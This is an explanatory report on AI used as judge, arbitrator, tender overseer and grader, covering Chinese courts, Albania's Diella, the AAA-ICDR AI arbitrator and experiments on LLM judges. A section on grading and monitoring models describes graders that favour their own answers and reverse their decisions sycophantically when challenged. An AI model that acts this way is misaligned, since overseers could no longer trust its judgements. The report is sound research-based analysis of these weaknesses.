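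There is no good evidence yet on whether the warnings have made sentences more consistent. Most of the reported benefits are of other kinds, and courts could achieve them without their judges agreeing more often. Zhiyu Li and Benjamin Chen surveyed roughly 1,000 internet users and interviewed more than 100 people seeking legal aid. Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China* summarises their conclusion that technology was helping courts deal with backlogs, work more efficiently and offer cheaper ways to settle disputes.

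Counting the software's warnings would not settle the question either, because a fall would show only that judges were following the software more closely. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's 1991 study had the same flaw. A better test would compare judges who receive cases at random, before and after their court introduced the warnings. Outside researchers would need a full set of judgments to do this, but Chinese courts have published far fewer since about 2021.

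### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, an AI minister depicted as a woman in traditional dress, would take charge of public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts. MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025) describes the original plan, under which Diella would manage and award every public contract with no human involvement in the bidding process. Rama said tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption" because nobody could bribe, threaten or befriend the software, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

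Opposition members of parliament banged on their desks when the government presented its programme, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They said the government would use Diella to hide corruption, but Fortune (2025) reports that they did not explain how. They boycotted the vote, and the programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament.

Diella has no independence from the government. The presidential decree that appointed Rama also made him directly responsible for Diella. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the state's digital services, launched Diella as a chatbot in January 2025 and oversees it. In February 2026 the IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker.

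The government's plan has since become more modest. Rama said in a 2026 speech that Albania was ready to start building its new electronic tender system (Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*). Diella would assemble a virtual file on each company from more than 40 public registers, so firms would no longer have to collect the paperwork for a bid. It would also supervise the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids. According to the government's summary, people will continue to make the decisions. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aims to bring AI into public tenders in autumn of the following year, apparently 2027 (Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*).

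There is no evidence of Diella's effect on outcomes, because there is no sign that it has decided a tender. Rama's own figures show an improvement that Diella did not cause. Contracts negotiated without a competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the latest full year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts had only one bidder, compared with 32.3% in the European Union.

Those figures would not reveal a rigged tender in which several companies took part, and prosecutors suspect this happened at AKSHI itself. Citing an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group. The officials allegedly took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors also suspect that someone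 kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he dropped appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The suspect contracts did not include Diella's development.

By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the agency's director, its deputy director and two technology company owners in the case, but none had been indicted. Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK* reported on 6 October that the former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, was still under investigation. The High Court had replaced her house arrest with a travel ban and twice-monthly reporting to the police. Six days later she spent more than three hours at the special prosecutors' office, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*.

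Much of the alleged scheme took place outside the step that an AI evaluator would control. According to the prosecutors' statement in Tirana Times, violence and intimidation made rival companies withdraw complaints, and some businessmen took part in tenders only for show. If two of three bids are shams and a fourth company has stayed away after a threat, a program that scores the three bids perfectly will still choose the company that the criminals wanted.

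AI could help with some of this by detecting when the same companies take turns winning or when a specification fits only one supplier, so Rama's plan to cover specifications as well as bids is sensible. But somebody has to decide which patterns the software looks for and who receives its warnings. *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, a New York Times article by Jakes, raises the question of whether someone could program Diella to ignore corruption. The government says that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but an audit by people who answer to the same ministers would offer little protection. The government has also not fully explained how Diella will oversee tenders.

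### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, two sides take a dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court, and the decision, called an award, is normally binding. The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) announced in September 2025 that they would offer an AI arbitrator. The service opened on 3 November. According to Mayer Brown (2025), this is the first time a major arbitration institution has used an AI tool to generate awards.

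The AI arbitrator handles only two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents, without a hearing, and only if the parties choose it. AAA-ICDR built it with McKinsey's AI division and trained it on more than 1,500 construction arbitration awards. Troutman describes it as "a supervised workflow" rather than a robot judge.

After the parties submit their documents, the software summarises their claims and the parties check the summaries. The software then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary, and signs and issues it.

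The parties' check is a safeguard that most people scored by parole tables and credit models never had. Suppose a subcontractor claims payment for extra work the contractor ordered on site, but the software describes the work as part of the original contract. The subcontractor can correct the mistake before it affects the award. The parties cannot as easily check what the software learned from past awards. If earlier arbitrators tended to reject claims for extra work without a signed order, and small firms more often lacked one, the drafts might continue that pattern. Whether the pattern was unfair would depend on what the contracts required.

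AAA-ICDR mainly promises to save time and money, and its leaflet advertises cost savings of at least 35%. Those are good reasons to use the service, but a faster or cheaper award may be no more impartial. The AAA-ICDR launch statement says that people remain at the core of every decision.

Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026), a short article written partly with AI, mentioned in March that the system had processed its first official case. There is no public count of the cases it had decided by late 2026, and no published study compares its awards with those of human arbitrators working alone.

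A study of that kind would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give the same files to a group of arbitrators, as Partridge and Eldridge did with federal judges, and give half of the arbitrators the AI's draft as well. If those with drafts agreed with one another more closely than those without, the tool would have reduced inconsistency.

It is also hard to tell how much the human arbitrator contributes. A Canadian decision set aside an arbitration award for overreliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how much reliance is too much, and how anyone would notice it in an award without obvious errors such as invented cases. AAA-ICDR could publish how often its arbitrators change a draft, but a low figure might mean good drafts or careless review. Planting errors in practice files would help to distinguish the two.

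### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much decision-making to delegate to AI. Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang both argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the suggestion that he favoured surrendering human free will "absurd", according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham,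 called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. These positions concern who should hold power and don't provide the missing evidence on whether AI decides more fairly. Amodei's distinction is hard to apply to an AI arbitrator, because drafting an award is a limited task that also involves judging which side should pay.

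## The argument that AI judges and overseers will be impartial

Some judges and legal scholars hope that language models will make rulings more objective by providing evidence of what legal words ordinarily mean, so that less depends on a judge's own choices. Pruss and Allen describe this hope and oppose it in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, one federal appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful, although the case was decided on another issue.

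The wider argument is that an AI judge would be more impartial than a human one, and so would an AI overseer, a model that grades or monitors people or other AI systems. It needs six premises:

1. Facts that should not matter influence human deciders.
2. Such facts influence AI deciders less.
3. A decider who is consistent is impartial.
4. The standard that the AI applies is itself fair.
5. The discretion taken from officials does not pass to whoever picks the model, writes its instructions or presents the case to it.
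6. People will find and correct the errors that remain.

Replacing people with AI does not reduce bias if irrelevant facts influence the AI as much as they influence people. An AI that applies an unfair standard entrenches the bias in it. If discretion passes to someone else, the bias may move with it.

### Sympathy and the law

The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 American federal judges an appeal based on a real war crimes case. A general had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the judges had to decide whether he was guilty even if he had not directed his help specifically at those crimes. Half of the judges received a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction, and half received one that favoured overturning it. The defendant also varied, with some judges reading about a man who regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission,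 and others about an unrepentant man who had mocked the tribunal.

The judges upheld the unrepentant man's conviction about 35 percentage points more often, while the precedent had no significant effect. None of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) put the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times. The defendant's character made no significant difference, but a precedent for overturning the conviction made the model about 22 percentage points less likely to uphold it. The model differed most from the judges when the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. It upheld the conviction in all 25 of those runs, compared with about 40% of the judges. In this respect it behaved more like the law students in an earlier version of the experiment.

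The comparison has some weaknesses. The judges had only an hour, and remorse is arguably relevant to the defendant's intent. GPT-4o could not process the whole trial judgment of about 164,000 words, so it worked from a summary it had written itself.

Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeats an experiment on a more ordinary case. A woman sued the friend whose driving had left her badly injured, and a court put her pain and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. The crash happened in one of these states and both people lived in the other, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied.

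In half of the files the court sat in Wyoming, where a firm rule selects the state where the accident happened. In the rest it sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied which person was more sympathetic, through details such as working as a paramedic or selling drugs.

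GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the 61 federal judges who had taken the original test did so 52% of the time. Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on either, but the evidence for the judges is weak because only a handful of them saw each of the eight versions of the case. The judges applied the cap about 21 percentage points more often when the defendant was the sympathetic one. The margin of error ran from 9 points less often to 52 points more often, so sympathy could have had a large effect on them or none.

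Irrelevant facts influence judges in real courts too, as when the less accurate bail judges detained more low-risk defendants after someone else's arrest.

Older rules excluded irrelevant facts by considering only those on a fixed list. The federal parole score counted nine items, so a prisoner's charm did not count toward it. A language model reads the whole file, including who was a paramedic and who sold drugs, so researchers have to test which facts affect its decisions. Posner and Saran's experiments are good evidence about sympathy, but they don't test other irrelevant influences.

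### The stronger advocate

A party should not win merely because it has the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models meet this standard, using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The real judges disagreed in every case, which suggests a competent lawyer could defend either side.

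Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments. The researchers then gave the facts and one argument for each side to 20 AI "judges", which were various models with different reasoning settings. Each advocate argued for either side at random. If the quality of the advocacy made no difference, each should have won half of its cases. The researchers measured the departure from half as

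persuadability = |first advocate's wins − second advocate's wins| ÷ (2 × number of cases).

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, persuadability is (75 − 25) ÷ 200, or 0.25, which is 25 percentage points above an even split. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to 71% of cases on average, depending on which model judged. The strongest advocate won between 63% and more than 90% of cases against the weakest.

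Suttle told Legal Futures, in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, that we cannot treat AI models as "objective analysts of law or facts". The warning is fair, but a good judge should also respond to good arguments, especially when the law allows two answers. Some of the advocates' success came from legal substance. When Suttle and Lillis matched an advocate against a copy of itself that had also seen the real lawyers' arguments, the better-informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. The study included no human judges, so it cannot show whether skilled advocacy sways AI judges more than human ones.

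The effect of argument order is harder to excuse. When the researchers presented the same parties and arguments in reverse order, the winner changed in 11% of cases for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58% for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, on its lowest reasoning setting. The 11% may be mostly chance, because when Gemini decided the cases without any arguments, between 8% and 11% of its answers differed from its usual one, so two runs on an identical file would sometimes disagree. Chance explains the 58% less easily, since tossing a coin would change the winner only half the time.

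GPT-5-nano looked less persuadable than most models in the main test, probably because it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones, so the better advocate gained little. Being unable to follow a skilled advocate's arguments does not make a judge more impartial than one who is easily swayed by them.

### Race, sex and dialect

Discrimination is a more serious fault than being swayed by advocacy, and researchers can test for it by changing one fact in a file. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, changing facts such as the defendant's sex or ethnicity, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers left out changes that could matter legally, such as a new occupation for a defendant accused of taking bribes. They compared the prison terms that 16 models gave to different versions of the same case,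 using 177,100 versions in all.

The study found bias across the models, and more for demographic facts than for others. Newer and larger models were not significantly fairer. Models whose sentences were closer to the real judges' sentences tended to be more biased. This may be because the real sentences were biased, so a model would have to reproduce that bias to match them.

A change as small as a pronoun can also affect a model's moral judgements. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) tested six families of models on 550 sentences, each in 27 versions that differed only in gender or pronoun. The proportion that the models labelled "fair" varied significantly between versions. The best-performing model, for example, was 19.6% more likely to give a "fair" label to third-person sentences about a non-binary person.

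The most uniform results concern dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared 19 models' ratings of texts in African American English and in standard American English. African American English has its own consistent grammatical rules, so using it is not a sign of poor education.

| Rating of texts in African American English | Models that gave it, out of 19 | Statistically significant in |
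|---|---|---|
| Less professional | 19 | 19 |
| Writer less educated | 19 | 19 |
| Writer less suitable to hire | 19 | 14 |
| Angrier | 19 | 9 |
| Writer less intelligent | 16 | 11 |

The models came from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. The pattern was much less uniform when names rather than dialect indicated race. A court or employer that removed names from its files, or tested a model only by swapping names, could therefore miss most of the problem. Dialect is a proxy for race here, much as an address can be in a risk score.

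These results are ratings of short texts, not verdicts, and human judges did not rate the same texts. Many people also look down on African American English, so the results don't show that AI is worse than people. They do show that a model unaffected by sympathy, as in Posner and Saran's experiments, may still be affected by race or sex.

### Models that grade and monitor

AI overseers often work as graders. Some compare two answers from another model, and the result determines which answer counts as good. Others score employees' messages for tone, and the scores determine which employee a manager talks to. The dialect results apply directly to scoring messages.

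A grader may also favour long answers, or its own writing. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of length by taking answers that contained a list and adding a reworded copy of it. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded answer about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 about 9%. Those models are several generations old, but the difference between them shows how much this bias can vary.

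Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) studied AI graders' preference for their own answers, using mathematics, coding and general knowledge questions with known solutions. Strong models mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were right. But when a strong model had answered incorrectly, it was especially prone to prefer its own answer. This bias was smaller when the grader first wrote out its reasoning at length. An overseer that checks copies of itself would therefore do worst on the mistakes it would have made too.

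A monitor must also keep to its judgement when someone objects. Suttle and Lillis asked models to decide a case from the facts alone, then gave them an argument for the other side. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the facts and the argument together in a fresh prompt, it reached the opposite decision in 11% of trials. When the same argument came as a reply to its earlier decision, it changed its answer in 55%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from training models to be helpful. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their answers after such replies in 11% of trials or fewer, so how often an overseer reverses its decision when challenged depends heavily on the model.

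### Consistency and the fairness of the standard

Even a perfectly consistent decider could be biased, so Hu and colleagues measured inconsistency and bias separately. Suppose, for example, that researchers change "man" to "woman" in 100 files.

| | Sentences that change | Direction | Effect on women's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 40 | 20 rise by 2 months, 20 fall by 2 months | none |
| Model Q | 10 | all rise by 6 months | +0.6 months |

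Model Q is more consistent, but it is the one that discriminates against women. Among the 16 real models, the less consistent ones tended to be less biased. Clark Tibbitts's parole form is the clearest historical example of consistent bias, because it counted race against every black prisoner no matter who filled it in.

The argument therefore also depends on the standard being fair, and Posner and Saran's car accident case shows that it can be hard to tell whether it is. The judges applied the damages cap in 31% of their decisions, although the reading of the law used in the experiment required it in 46%. They departed from that reading more under South Dakota's loose standard than under Wyoming's firm rule. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation, and that the looser standard gave them room to avoid doing so. Others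 may have confused the facts, such as where the plaintiff lived.

The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional in 2019, after the judges had taken the test, and courts in other states have rejected similar caps. GPT-5 applied the cap whenever the experiment's version of the law called for it. Posner calls this formalism, which means following legal rules whatever the result. In a lecture in April 2026, he noted that law students do the same and asked whether we would want them to be judges.

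Formalism has a stronger case than that question suggests. If some judges apply a cap and others refuse, the injured woman's award depends on which judge hears her case. Marvin Frankel made the same complaint about sentencing. Parties also need to know in advance what the law requires. But Posner and Saran doubt that the judges were wrong as often as the 52% figure implies, because South Dakota's standard arguably allows either state's law. If it does, GPT-5's perfect score partly reflects agreement with one contestable reading.

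The crack cocaine penalties are a harder test. A perfectly formalist judge would have applied the 100-to-1 ratio to every defendant while it was binding. The Supreme Court later allowed judges to reject the crack guideline but did not require them to. Even if an AI followed the law exactly, somebody would have to decide in advance how it should use that kind of permission.

### Who chooses the model and writes its instructions

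Posner and Saran put the car accident case to eight models in all, and their results differed widely.

| Decider | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 reached 50% because it always followed South Dakota's standard and never followed Wyoming's rule. It always chose the state where both people lived. If a Wyoming court used GPT-4.1 for a crash in Kansas between two Nebraskans, the injured woman would get $750,000. With GPT-5, she would get $250,000. An official who chose between these models would, perhaps unknowingly, decide the outcome of every such case.

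A court could avoid this problem by testing models and picking one that follows the rule. The choice is harder where lawyers disagree, as they long have over whether a contract is a promise that people ought to keep or an option to pay damages instead. Rizner, who discusses this dispute in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, calls the choice of model an exercise of legal judgement. He works for a company that sells legal software, but the argument does not require trusting him. If two models lean towards different sides of the dispute, no accuracy test can settle which one a court should buy.

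Instructions to a model can also have effects their writer did not intend. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account in the war crimes case. The defendant's character still had no significant effect on its decisions, but precedent no longer had one either. An official who added such a line to make the model more humane could have made it less likely to follow precedent. GPT-5, by contrast, still followed the law in every run of the car accident case after the researchers told it that it was part of an experiment and asked it to consider sympathy directly.

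Whoever presents the case also has influence. An AI judge that worked only from the parties' documents would depend on those parties, much as judges under the binding guidelines depended on prosecutors' charges. Suttle and Lillis's results suggest that a party could gain a further advantage by paying for a better AI advocate.

A lawyer with a copy of the AI judge could also test ten versions of an argument before filing one that wins, which is not possible with a human judge. A court could reduce this risk by keeping its model secret or deciding each case with several models, but secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to look for errors.

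As with federal prosecutors, the shift in power is a reason to check whether the people who gain this influence are biased, but not to assume that they are.

### Whether anyone finds the errors

A written ruling should help people find mistakes, but it can hide the real reason for a decision. The human judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned the defendant's character, although it affected their decisions. Posner said in his lecture that AI models give plausible legal arguments, but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

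GPT-4o's explanations matched its verdicts in the war crimes case, while three of the 31 judges gave reasons that supported the opposite verdict. That makes the model's rulings easier to check for errors. But they might not reveal bias, since a model could give coherent reasons based on precedent in every case and still sentence one group more harshly.

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) reports that legal language models relied too heavily on false information that looked authoritative, even when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. Superficial formatting also affected them. Larger models were more vulnerable, so a court cannot count on a bigger model to solve the problem.

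Institutions also tend to choose tests that their own systems will pass, as the Sentencing Commission did in its 1991 study of the guidelines. A company would make the same mistake if it judged an AI grader by how often it agreed with earlier grades or with another copy of the same model. An audit is more informative if outsiders choose which facts to change in the test cases and publish the results.

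The long delay in reducing the crack ratio showed that finding an error is not enough to correct it. A developer can retrain a model much faster, but it has to be willing, and the courts that use the model may have no power to compel it.

### Where the comparison with older rules fails

In some ways the older rules make a better case for mechanical decisions than AI does. The sentencing table was public, and a defendant could work through it by hand. The bank robber in the earlier example could see how much his threat had added to the range, and his lawyer could dispute that increase. Nobody can trace a language model's decision that way, even with full access to the model.

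A table also gives the same answer every time. Posner and Saran cite a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which older models sometimes gave different answers to the same legal question, even on settings meant to remove randomness. Some models did this on up to half of the questions. Language models are therefore not strictly mechanical rules, although the newest ones came close to behaving like them in the car accident case.

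The table stays in force until someone formally changes it, while a company can withdraw a model at any time. Google retired the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis ran their follow-up tests, so they had to use its successor. A prisoner who challenged an AI's decision years later might find that nobody could run the model anymore.

One model's error also repeats in every case, which can be better for most individuals but worse for a group. Suppose 100 judges each hear the same number of cases. For the same crime, 55 of them give group B 6 months more than group A, and 45 give it 6 months less. The average gap is only 0.6 months because most of the differences cancel out. If one model replaced all the judges and always gave group B 2 months more, it would treat defendants more equally than any of the judges did, but the average gap between the groups would more than triple.

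In other ways, comparing AI with the older rules makes it look worse than it is. Parole tables and credit scores could count only the facts their designers had listed. A language model can read a doctor's letter or an unusual excuse for a late payment, so it might handle some of the exceptions that made overrides necessary. But reading such material also exposes it to irrelevant facts that a nine-item score excluded.

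The greatest advantage of AI is that researchers can run the same model on altered versions of a case. They can change one fact, such as the defendant's race, run the case again and repeat this thousands of times before the model judges a real defendant. A human judge would remember the file, so to measure how race affects her decisions, researchers have to compare different defendants and may not account for every other difference between them.

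This method may not isolate the effect of race. Posner and Saran discuss the concern that changing one detail may lead a model to fill in others, so a new name might also suggest a different neighbourhood or income. The method also reveals only the biases that someone thinks to test for, as the difference between names and dialect shows. Even so, it could have settled questions that remain open about the older reforms. Rehavi and Starr, for example, could not prove that prosecutors had discriminated. If a model had made those charging decisions, the researchers could have changed the race in each file and counted how many charges changed.
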